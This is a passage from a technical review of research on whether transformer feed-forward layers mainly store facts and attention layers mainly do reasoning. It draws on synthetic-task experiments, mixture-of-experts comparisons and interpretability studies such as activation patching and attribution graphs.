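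Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, object that the depth account ignores a model's uncertainty about which task a prompt sets. In their theory, worked examples help because they show the model how to split a problem into smaller tasks it mastered in pretraining. This can't explain the rotation results, because those models only ever had one task. Both effects could easily be present when a general-purpose model answers a vague question, and erasing the chain removes both.

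### What training finds

An impossibility theorem of this kind covers every setting of the weights, so training cannot overcome it. A positive result shows only that some setting works, though training sometimes finds it. When Sanford and colleagues trained small models on up to 16 hops, those with four, five and six layers learned up to 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively, as expected from the doubling trick. The models' attention patterns also closely matched the pointers in the construction.

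He and colleagues found a case where training fails. They replaced the rotations with another set of 60 elements, whose combination rule is simple enough for a shallow circuit to get every answer right. Without written steps, their models scored only about 25% on lists of 128. In another test on the rotations, models that wrote down only some of the running results did no better than guessing. Depth is unlikely to explain this failure when a step covers just two rotations, since four-layer models could track about 30 without writing anything down. So an architecture may be capable of a task even when a trained model can't do it.

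The theorems leave more unsettled about feed-forward layers. Hopping through a string requires only lookup, but combining rotations also requires a calculation once attention has brought two of them together. There are 3,600 possible pairs, and the model has to store or compute the result for each. The round-counting proofs allow this work at every position without counting it, so they set a minimum for attention but not for feed-forward layers. They are therefore compatible with a model whose feed-forward layers do most of the inference.

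## Small models trained to separate memory from reasoning

To find out what feed-forward layers learn, researchers train small models from scratch and change one component at a time. They choose the training data, so they know which answers a model could have memorized and which it has to work out.

### A lookup task with a competing habit

Chen, Bruna and Bietti designed a task in which every question has two likely answers, one that the model must find in the text and one that it can learn during training. The model reads 256 characters of random text with letter statistics taken from Shakespeare. One character, the trigger, appears repeatedly. Half the time the next character is the target, which stays the same within a text but differs between texts. Otherwise it is a noise token, which is the same in every text. If the trigger is "q", the target is "m" and the noise token is "#", a text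 might contain "qm", "q#" and "qm" again before ending in "q". The model has to look back through the text to predict "m", but it can predict "#" if it has learned that "#" often follows "q".

After training, a two-layer transformer gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, matching the data. When the researchers deleted its second feed-forward layer, the probability of the target rose to about 0.98. The deleted layer had stored the tendency to predict the noise token. The second attention layer retrieved the correct answer by attending to places where the target followed the trigger and skipping those where the noise token did. Within about five training steps, the model predicted the noise token almost every time, and it learned to find the target only later.

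Chen and colleagues explain this order with a simplified model that has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, with all the weights starting at zero. Let $\Delta$ be the noise token's lead over the next-best token in a layer's output, $\alpha$ the noise level, $N$ the vocabulary size, $m$ the number of training texts and $\eta$ a layer's learning rate. After one training step, leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming that texts are at least $N$ tokens long,

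$$|\Delta_{\text{ff}} - \eta_{\text{ff}}\,\alpha| \lesssim \frac{\eta_{\text{ff}}}{\sqrt m}, \qquad \left|\Delta_{\text{attn}} - \frac{\eta_{\text{attn}}\,\alpha}{N}\right| \lesssim \eta_{\text{attn}}\left(\frac{1}{N\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

The right-hand sides bound the error from having only $m$ texts. In the feed-forward layer, the signal $\alpha$ exceeds this error after a few texts. In the attention layer, the signal is $N$ times weaker and needs about $N$ texts to exceed the error. The layers differ because the feed-forward layer reads only the last token, which is always the trigger, so every text pushes the same weights in the same direction. An untrained attention layer averages the whole text evenly, which spreads the signal across the vocabulary.

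Their second theorem shows that once the feed-forward layer has learned the habit, the gradient pushes attention towards triggers followed by the target and away from triggers followed by noise. The proof relies on the noise token being rarer in the text than other tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that the result would be reversed if the noise token were more common.

The architecture also affects where the model stores the habit. When the researchers deleted the first feed-forward layer instead of the second, the model predicted the noise token with high probability. Either that layer helped with the lookup or later layers had learned to rely on its output. In a version whose second feed-forward layer was linear, deleting either feed-forward layer helped. A version with no feed-forward layers seems to have stored the habit in its attention layers' value matrices. Training tends to put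 simple associations in feed-forward layers because those layers learn them fastest, but attention layers can store them too.

These definitions partly determine the result. Chen and colleagues count a prediction as in-context reasoning if it depends on several tokens in the context, and as a distributional association if it depends only on the last one. In-context reasoning therefore needs attention by construction, so this experiment could never have located it in the feed-forward layers alone. The distributional association could have been in attention too, and the 0.98 is informative because it largely rules that out for this model. The definition also makes factual recall a kind of reasoning, since naming a city's country means combining the city with the relation in question, although the common view is that this is memory.

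The order of learning was similar in Pythia, a family of language models with hundreds of saved checkpoints from training. Chen and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on 100 unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". Between steps 10 and 1,000, the model consistently predicted "the". After about 2,000 steps, it began to give the correct name a higher probability than "the". At step 14,000, the name was 2.3 times as likely as "the". Replacing one feed-forward matrix with a low-rank approximation, a method called LASER, raised that ratio to 12.3.

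The same treatment had mixed effects on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that take several steps. With one worked example in the prompt, the language model Phi-3 improved from 56.0% to 66.1%. With eight examples, it fell from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56.0% to 53.8%. Perhaps the stored habits interfere mainly when the prompt gives the model little guidance.

### Freezing parts before training

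Dong, Noci and colleagues froze one part of each model at its random starting values before training, instead of deleting layers from a finished model, so that the other parts could adapt. One model has frozen feed-forward layers, another has frozen query and key matrices, and a third is the model with fixed random attention weights. The table shows accuracy in percent unless it gives another unit. A dash means the comparison leaves that model out.

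| Task | Fully trained | Feed-forward layers frozen | Queries and keys frozen | Attention weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from context, up to 30 pairs | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Multi-hop lookup ("adcada") | 99.99 | 99.89 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.6 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced parentheses | 95.8 | – | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Memorizing random pairs | 100 | 19 | 69 | 67 |
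| Bits stored per trainable parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

Freezing the random query and key matrices hardly affects the lookup tasks, because training can still change the vectors they compare, and this is enough to produce heads that attend to the right position. Fixed attention weights fail on these tasks because no head can attend to different positions for different prompts. They also make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 3.73 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 3.07 for frozen queries and keys and 2.78 for the full model.

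Freezing the feed-forward layers barely reduces performance on either lookup task, even the one with several hops. This is good evidence for the common view, at least for lookup. But the frozen layers still apply a random nonlinear function to every vector, so these tasks may still need the layers even though they don't need trained feed-forward weights.

Addition suggests the opposite, because the feed-forward layers must perform most of it. With fixed attention weights, an attention layer computes the same linear mixture of positions for every sum, but carrying a digit is nonlinear, and nearly all the nonlinear computation takes place in the feed-forward layers. A fixed pattern is enough here because both numbers always have ten digits, so the digits are always in the same places. If addition counts as reasoning, then feed-forward layers can perform reasoning once attention has supplied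 the inputs.

In the memorization test, the model has to learn 262,144 random pairs, each containing nine bits of information. Freezing the feed-forward layers causes the model to miss the most pairs, as the common view predicts. But freezing the query and key matrices, which are only 8% of the trainable weights, still causes it to miss 31% of them. That is a loss of about 11 bits per frozen weight, far more than the three bits per weight that the full model stores. The query and key matrices therefore probably help the other layers store pairs by giving those layers better inputs, rather than storing the missing pairs themselves.

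Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers collaborate on memorization. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) found something similar after inserting purpose-built fact-storing feed-forward layers into small transformers. The models stored roughly two to eight times as many facts when judged by training accuracy alone as they did under a stricter criterion, which suggests that the surrounding attention layer's parameters also helped store facts.

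### Adding experts without adding computation

Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model increases storage but adds almost no computation per token, so researchers can test the effect of storage separately. Adding feed-forward weights to a dense model increases both, so they can't tell which one made the difference.

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) began by comparing memory and reasoning on two artificial tasks. In the first, 12-layer models memorized phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries, each pairing a five-letter name with an eight-digit number. The researchers recorded the largest book each model could recite with at least 90% accuracy. Its size rose with the model's total number of parameters, even when few of them were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many parameters.

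In the second task, models trained on a million random graphs had to find the shortest path between two points in new graphs with 50 points. Adding experts barely improved accuracy, which increased with the number of active parameters instead.

The paper's graph theorem suggests a reason. Take a one-layer transformer that reads a graph's edges and must decide whether a path of exactly two edges connects a start point to an end point, which amounts to asking whether the two have a neighbour in common. With $H$ heads of width $m$, a graph of $|V|$ points and an input of $N$ tokens, the model needs

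$$mH = \Omega\!\left(\frac{|V|}{\log N}\right)$$

whatever the number of experts. A dense model of width $|V|$ can solve the problem with a single head. The head averages all the relevant tokens, so the entry for point $i$ becomes $1/|V|$ if $i$ is a neighbour of one end and $2/|V|$ if it is a neighbour of both. The feed-forward layer then checks whether any entry exceeds $1/|V|$.

A mixture with $K$ experts must be about $\sqrt{K}$ times narrower than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, because the parameter count grows with the square of the width. A 64-expert mixture with as many parameters as a dense model of width 1,024 would have a width of about 128. With enough experts, the mixture becomes too narrow to solve a problem that the dense model can solve.

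But this theorem is weaker evidence about feed-forward layers than it seems. Its proof is a communication argument, like those for function composition, and allows any computation after the attention layer. The experts fail because a narrow attention layer can't pass them enough information about the graph. A dense model of the same width would fail too. The theorem also covers only one layer. It is best read as a caution against using parameters to add experts when the model needs more width.

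Jelassi and colleagues prove that a mixture of experts can memorize with fewer active parameters than a dense model. To memorize arbitrary labels for $n$ random inputs, a dense model needs about $n$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and uses all of them on every input. A mixture also needs about $n$ parameters in total, but it can use only about $\sqrt{nm}$ of them on each input, where $m$ is the width. For a million inputs and a width of 100, that is on the order of 10,000 active parameters.

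They then trained 20-layer language models with up to 2.1 billion parameters, some on general text and some on mathematics. Accuracy on world-knowledge questions again rose with total parameters. On commonsense and mathematics benchmarks, mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models of the same total size. Among models that predicted held-out text equally well, mixtures were better than dense models at world knowledge and about equal at reasoning.

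Mixtures may also memorize maths problems more than dense models do. Jelassi and colleagues compared accuracy on 6,319 training problems with accuracy on similar test problems. Above 159 million parameters, the gap was larger for mixtures than for dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which tested models with up to 8.5 billion parameters, also reports that mixtures overfit more to repeated data.

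Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) found, however, that mixtures with about 20% of their parameters active beat dense models of the same total size, given the same training compute and stock of data. For *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, they trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. A mixture uses less compute per token, so it could process more tokens for the same total compute, and the researchers repeated data to supply the extra tokens. Jelassi and colleagues had instead given every model the same amount of text, which left the mixtures with less training compute. The two studies are consistent if reasoning depends on computation, whether a model uses it on each token or on more tokens.

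### Running more experts per token

Jelassi and colleagues always routed each token to two experts, so they could raise the active parameter count only by making the model wider, which also enlarges the attention layers and the residual stream. Their results therefore can't show whether reasoning benefits from more feed-forward computation or just from more width.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, also varied how many experts the router picks. Picking more experts adds feed-forward computation without changing the size of the attention layers.

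| Language-model experiments | Jelassi and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 20 | 16 |
| Width of mixtures | 256 to 1,024 | 512 to 2,048 |
| Experts per block | 8 to 64 (256 in one model) | 8 to 256 |
| Experts used per token | 2 | 2 to 16 |
| Training tokens | about 65 billion | 125 billion |

Adding experts to Nakamura and colleagues' models steadily lowered training loss and steadily improved results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of a short passage. On the maths benchmark GSM8K and a harder variant of it, results improved up to a point and then got worse, even though training loss kept falling. Models that ran more experts per token got further before their results declined and reached better scores. They were also better at maths than models with the same training loss that ran fewer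 experts per token.

The best number of experts therefore depended on the task. With a fixed number of active parameters, sparser models always did better on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. On maths, sparser models did better when there were few active parameters, and denser models did better when there were many. The researchers then trained another group of models mostly on Python code and found the same pattern on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems.

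The decline doesn't seem to come from too little training or test-time computation after pretraining. Nakamura and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each GSM8K question and took the most common one. They also trained the models further on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. Both methods raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse. In a model trained with two experts per token, activating more at test time brought no lasting gain, so the extra computation is apparently needed during training.

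If the router picks twice as many experts per token, each expert also trains on twice as many tokens on average, which makes the result harder to interpret. Nakamura and colleagues think reasoning needs both computation per token and enough data per parameter. In their experiments, maths accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens for each parameter in the whole model, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens.

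That figure is probably not a general rule, because nearly every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio could change only with model size. In one further test, the researchers trained one model on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion. Its tokens per parameter rose eightfold, and its GSM8K score still rose from 31.8% to 36.3%. Its TriviaQA score rose much more, from 27.9% to 53.5%, but most of the added text was general web pages with little mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that with more data of the right kind, the best model for reasoning could well be sparser.

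The two studies also differ on what counts as reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues use HellaSwag to measure reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues use it to measure memorization. It isn't obvious who is right, since guessing how an everyday scene continues draws on both memory and reasoning. The maths results are easier to compare. In both studies, adding experts helps much less on maths than on trivia.

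Extra feed-forward storage mostly adds knowledge, while feed-forward computation per token still matters for reasoning. When compressing a model, running fewer experts per token is therefore riskier for maths than deleting experts to save storage, because it cuts the computation that maths seems to need.

### Repeated layers and lookup tables

Looped transformers run the same few layers several times for each token, which adds computation without adding parameters. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, argue that many reasoning problems need a lot of depth but not necessarily many parameters. According to the summary in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Saunshi and colleagues found that a looped model does about as well on reasoning as an ordinary model of the same total depth, but much worse on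 memorization. Similarly, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that running a model's layers four times instead of once barely changes the number of facts it can store.

Looping a few layers can work better than stacking many separate ones. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained models to follow a chain of hops through a permutation. A four-layer model looped eight times solved the first six hops in one of three training runs, whereas an ordinary 32-layer model, with eight times the parameters, never got past the first. One successful run in three is weak evidence, and the results of larger tests are less clear. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), looping improved performance on mathematics and did little for commonsense questions, but the models had only about 200 million parameters, and maths was measured by how well they predicted text, not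 by how many problems they solved. Comparisons in ordinary pretraining have given mixed results. A loop repeats attention as well as the feed-forward layers, so these experiments can separate computation from storage but can't show which kind of layer does the useful computing.

The most awkward result for a neat split between storage and reasoning comes from Engram, DeepSeek's lookup table for short sequences of tokens. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 routed experts per block. The other had 55 and used the parameters this saved for a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram table. If storage helped only with knowledge, replacing experts with a table should mainly have affected the factual tests:

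| Benchmark | 72 experts | 55 experts and Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about less popular subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The largest reported gain is on BBH. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the lookup table does some of the early layers' routine work. An ordinary model may need six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, while a table can supply the name at once and leave more layers free for other processing. Consistent with this, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the comparison model. In smaller models, the best split gave the table 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters, and prediction got worse when the table's share was much larger. A store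 of common phrases that needs little computation can therefore help reasoning by freeing layers for it, but it can't replace the computation those layers do.

The Engram model had 55 experts per block and a table throughout training, rather than 72 experts, so its other layers adapted to that design. Expert pruning would delete 17 experts per block from the finished 72-expert model, removing weights that the remaining layers had learned to use.

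## Interventions on multi-hop and logical questions

Researchers can change a large pretrained model's internal states while it answers a question, even though they can't choose what it has learned. If changing one layer's output changes the answer, that layer had some part in producing the original answer. This evidence comes from the kind of model that engineers compress, but it depends heavily on which layers the researchers change.

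### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of a model into another. Meng and colleagues used it to trace facts like the location of the Space Needle. Nguyen and colleagues use it on written deduction, where a model reads some facts and rules and writes out one inference after another. To test whether an attention head helps choose the next premise, they need three runs:

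1. In the clean run, the model reads the original problem, in which the next premise should be A. The researchers save the head's output.
2. In the altered run, they change a fact so that the next premise should be B, keeping the prompt's length and format the same.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the altered problem again, but the researchers overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Everything after the head runs as usual.

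Let $y$ be the model's score for A minus its score for B. The recovered fraction is

$$R = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{altered}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{altered}}}$$

Suppose A leads by 4 in the clean run, trails by 2 in the altered run and leads by 1 in the patched run. Then

$$R = \frac{1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = 0.5$$

Restoring this one head brings back half of the lost preference for A. By the same formula, Meng and colleagues recovered at most 35% by restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token, and 9% by restoring attention outputs.

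Researchers can also run the test in reverse, copying an altered output into the clean run to see how much it damages the answer. The two tests can give different results. When two heads carry the same information, restoring either one repairs the altered run, but damaging only one has little effect on the clean run. When the model needs both heads, damaging either one spoils the answer, but restoring only one doesn't help. For the same reasons, the fractions recovered by restoring different components don't have to add up to 1.

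### Two-hop questions

A model can store both facts needed for a two-hop question and still get the answer wrong. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examines such failures in LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B. In 36% of 200 examples, the model stopped after the first hop. When asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, LLaMA-2-7B answered "France". In another 12%, the model took a shortcut. When asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, it answered "Italy", where Chinaglia came from, instead of "England", the home of football.

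Li and colleagues applied the model's final output matrix to the residual stream after each block, a technique called the logit lens, to see what intermediate results the model had computed. On average, the probability of the bridge entity peaked in the middle blocks, before that of the final answer. In the failures they examined, the bridge entity never appeared, appeared only weakly, or appeared in the last block, too late to be used. They then edited the residual stream to minimize the bridge entity's score. In blocks 15 to 20, this made the correct answer less likely, while doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect, which shows that the model was using the intermediate result.

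They also looked for the layers responsible by running each failed question and its second hop alone ("the home country of association football"), then copying one layer's output at a time from the second-hop run into the full-question run. Copying the attention outputs of layers 18 and 19 at the last token raised the probability of the correct answer most. Editing the output projection of an attention layer chosen this way helped with reworded questions too. The share on which LLaMA-2-7B preferred the correct answer to its original wrong one rose from 35.7% to 52.9%.

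This result seems to favour attention as the place where two-hop reasoning happens, but the comparison gives attention an advantage. The easy question names the bridge entity, so attention only has to fetch it from the text, while in the hard question some layer has to produce it first. Copying the attention output from the easy question into the hard one supplies the entity and skips the step that may have failed. Swapping one layer at a time could also miss work that many feed-forward layers share.

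In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied the depth at which each hop takes place. They wrote 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and removed those that a model could answer with part of the first hop missing. To read an intermediate vector, they copied it into a separate prompt that makes the model describe the entity the vector represents. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) first became readable at the word "Imagine" after about 9 blocks on average, and the answer (Yoko Ono) at the last token after 13 or 14. When it answered incorrectly, the bridge entity became readable after about 12 blocks. In three of the other five models, the bridge entity also became readable later when the model answered incorrectly, though in one of them the difference was tiny.

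Identifying Lennon late matters because a transformer can't go back to an earlier layer within a single pass. If only the lower feed-forward layers store whom he married, a model that identifies him in block 12 may have already passed the layers it needs. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied the vector from a later block back into an earlier one, at the same position, and let the model continue from there. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of blocks produced the correct answer. A 32-block model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some of these successes may be luck.

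Attention and feed-forward layers both seem to contribute to the answer. In 78% to 97% of correct answers, at least one of three tests detected information about the bridge entity moving to the last token, mostly in the middle blocks. In higher blocks, feed-forward layers did more to produce the answer. When LLaMA 3 70B answered correctly, the predicted token was the top prediction of some feed-forward output 48.1% of the time and of some attention output 21.9% of the time. The feed-forward share was also larger for correct answers from the other five models. These percentages come from reading the outputs without changing them, so they are weaker evidence than the back-patching.

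The two studies' results are consistent if attention brings Lennon to the last position and the feed-forward layers there recall the spouse. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar order, with the bridge entity in place by layer 5 and the answer becoming more likely only in later layers. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), a model with only embeddings and a feed-forward layer closely reproduces how a transformer solves an artificial two-hop task. On this account, recalling a fact is one step of the inference. Compressing the upper feed-forward layers could then damage two-hop reasoning even if the model still answers each hop correctly when asked separately.

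Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, doubt that models always take the hops in order. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. The models followed the expected order on two-hop questions, but often didn't on longer ones. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the last token after 4.2 blocks on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject only after 5.6. They suggest that early feed-forward layers recall many related entities at once, and that later attention layers pick out the relevant one. In support, they found that disturbing late attention outputs at the last token did more damage on questions with more hops.

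The early answers could also be good guesses. Liu and colleagues kept questions for which the model got every hop right separately, but it could still have guessed the answer from the wording of the whole question. They compare the early signal to intuition and found that it influenced the answer more in GPT-J, the weaker model. A model that reaches the answer without the intermediate result isn't doing multi-step reasoning in the strict sense. Two-hop reasoning without written steps is also fragile. In *Physics of Language Models*, the largest models did slightly better than guessing, but they mostly lost this advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

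### Deduction, abstraction and written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a small number of heads seems to control each decision. Nguyen and colleagues found that models were least certain at three points in a deduction: choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. For each decision, they selected the 30 heads with the highest recovered fractions in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of the total. Restoring all 30 at the token before the decision recovered nearly all of the lost preference for the right premise or rule, and roughly 60% to 85% for the decision about adding another premise. Four other models gave similar results. The heads that read facts and rules from the problem were in earlier layers, and this reading was spread over more heads.

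The researchers then disabled the most important heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total. The models made almost no correct inferences on the synthetic problems, though they still wrote in the right format. On two deduction benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, phi-4's accuracy fell to 35% and 41%, close to chance. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did far less damage. Scores on the MMLU exam questions also fell, but less than scores on deduction.

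These heads are clearly important for deduction in these models. It is less clear whether they perform the inference, because the study examined only attention heads. A head that selects a rule reads vectors that earlier feed-forward layers helped to write, and later feed-forward layers process its output. Restoring the head changes everything downstream of it, so feed-forward layers could be performing much of the inference even when the recovered fraction is 1. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that feed-forward layers may contribute.

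Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for separate recall and reasoning circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 30 recall and 30 reasoning questions, including puzzles that require working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. Disabling the components associated with recall lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling those associated with reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. Disabling random components lowered both accuracies by 2%.

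There were only 30 questions of each kind, so these effects amount to four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions are very easy. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, so the model could answer by repeating the only continent in the prompt. The abstract associates reasoning with the deeper layers, but the three layers that most consistently favoured reasoning were layers 1, 2 and 18 of 28.

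The experiment can't separate the effects of attention and feed-forward layers either, because it disabled parts of both together. If anything, the measurements suggest that each kind of layer handles both recall and reasoning. Fartale and colleagues counted 239 attention heads that favoured recall and 219 that favoured reasoning. About a third of the feed-forward units also favoured one task or the other, with clusters for recall around layer 4 and for reasoning around layer 22.

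Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found signs of abstraction in the middle blocks. They gave models patterns like "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule but share no words. They trained a simple classifier on patterns from one vocabulary to identify the rule from what each block adds to the residual stream, then tested it on patterns from the other. The classifier worked best on the middle blocks, where the words themselves were harder to recover. Skipping a middle block also disturbed later blocks more than skipping one near the bottom or top.

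These tests treat each block as a unit, but the researchers also ranked individual attention heads by how much information they carried jointly with other heads from one generated token to the next. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when they removed the highest-ranked heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the lowest-ranked heads first. The ranking used only ten GSM8K questions and considered only the size of each head's output, so it's a rough guide at best. When the researchers applied the same measure to feed-forward layers alone, it changed gradually with depth instead of showing a distinct group of middle layers. Where "abstraction" appears therefore depends partly on which kind of layer they measure.

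In reasoning models, the final answer must also draw on a long written chain of reasoning. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that, as the models write their answers, certain heads in the middle layers move their attention along the chain in step with the answer. In one incorrect solution, the model suddenly wrote that a constant C was 0 while one of these heads was attending strongly to an earlier remark that a different term was 0, which probably explains the mistake.

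The researchers then patched between paired questions, such as one asking whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and another asking the same about a hexagon. Copying the residual stream from one question to the other at the token where the chain states the result recovered up to about half of the difference in the final answer. Patching this token stopped having an effect in the middle blocks, around where patching the last tokens before the answer began to have one. The result evidently moved from the chain to the answer in those blocks through attention, since only attention moves information between tokens.

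That doesn't show whether the identified heads moved the result, since the researchers chose them by attention weight and never patched them individually. The experiment also can't show which layers computed the result, because attention and feed-forward layers both write to the residual stream.

### Attribution graphs and the choice of what to measure

Studies of this kind tend to find reasoning in whichever components they examine. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, examined attention heads and found reasoning heads. Anthropic's attribution graphs are instead biased toward the feed-forward layers, because they present the steps of a computation as features of those layers.

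To build these graphs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a replacement for a model's feed-forward layers. It approximates their outputs using a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognizable ideas, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers freeze the attention weights ($A_{t,s}$ in the earlier formula) at the values they took on that prompt. With these weights and the normalization fixed, attention becomes a linear operation, so the direct effect of feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ is simply

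$$a_i\, w_{i \to j}$$

where $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_{i \to j}$ is a fixed weight for that prompt.

The best-known example uses Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes the graph as leading from Dallas to Texas, and then from "Texas" and "say a capital" to Austin. The original paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the researchers could also manipulate the Texas step. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, hosts a graph of the same prompt for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

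This is good evidence that the model represents the intermediate result and uses it. But it can't show that feed-forward layers rather than attention layers do the reasoning, because the method includes attention only in the connections between features, not as a step. The graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to one position and not another. The replacement is imperfect too, so the researchers add a correction for each prompt they study. In an 18-layer test model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

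Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write that leaving out this part of attention made the graphs useless for many prompts. When Haiku read a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ended in "Aunt", for example, the original graph indicated that the model predicted "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally". Their extension explains the attention score itself. The score is a product of two residual-stream vectors, so if each vector is approximately a sum of features $f_i$ with activations $a_i$, the score splits into pairs:

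$$q_t \cdot k_s = h_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K h_s \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\, a_j(s)\; f_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K f_j$$

A large term means that feature $i$ at the current position directs attention to feature $j$ at an earlier one. In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

Another example suggests that attention sometimes does more than fetch information. When Haiku is asked in French for the opposite of "small", it answers "large". The original graph connected "small" to "large" but didn't show how the meaning changed. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of attention heads carried this connection, and that their attention depended on features for "opposite". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model began to predict synonyms of "small". These heads therefore seem to perform part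 of the inference by helping to turn one concept into another.

The studies differ in what they could have found:

| Study | What the researchers changed or tracked | Can it compare the two kinds of layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Single attention and feed-forward outputs | Yes, but the swap favours attention |
| Liu and colleagues | Single attention and feed-forward outputs | Yes, for recall of chained facts |
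| Nguyen and colleagues | Attention heads | No |
| Fartale and colleagues | Layers, heads and feed-forward units together | No |
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | The residual stream | No |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Feed-forward features, with attention frozen | No |

Only two of these six allow a direct comparison of attention and feed-forward layers, and both concern chains of facts learned in training. The common view depends on feed-forward layers mattering less than attention for logical deduction, but none of the six tests this.

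### Self-repair and the limits of tracing

The "hydra effect" that Barez and colleagues warn about, also called self-repair, seems to occur in the Aunt Sally example. To stop Haiku from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3% to 10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that heads in later layers had been compensating by attending to "Sally".

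Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that disabling the most important heads for reading facts and rules often did little damage, probably because other heads read the same information. On MMLU, disabling the heads for one of the three decisions lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and phi-4 about as much as disabling random heads, but disabling all three groups together lowered them more. The researchers think the larger intervention also disabled the backup heads.

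Self-repair can make a component look unnecessary, but it works only while the backups remain. A method that tests heads one at a time could rate both a head and its backup as unnecessary and delete both. This is one reason importance scores can be unreliable.

Disabling a component can also exaggerate its importance. Nguyen and colleagues set head outputs to zero, which they note can push the model into internal states that did not occur in training. Some of the lost accuracy may come from that disruption rather than from losing what the heads computed. Replacing an output with its average usually disturbs the model less.

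Even an accurate trace may be a poor guide to which weights to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced facts in GPT-J with Meng and colleagues' method and then tried to edit them in different feed-forward layers. The strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work, and they could often rewrite a fact in a layer where tracing had found little sign of it. This is possible because tracing measures which states carry a fact to the answer, while an edit only has to add enough new information somewhere along the route to change that answer.

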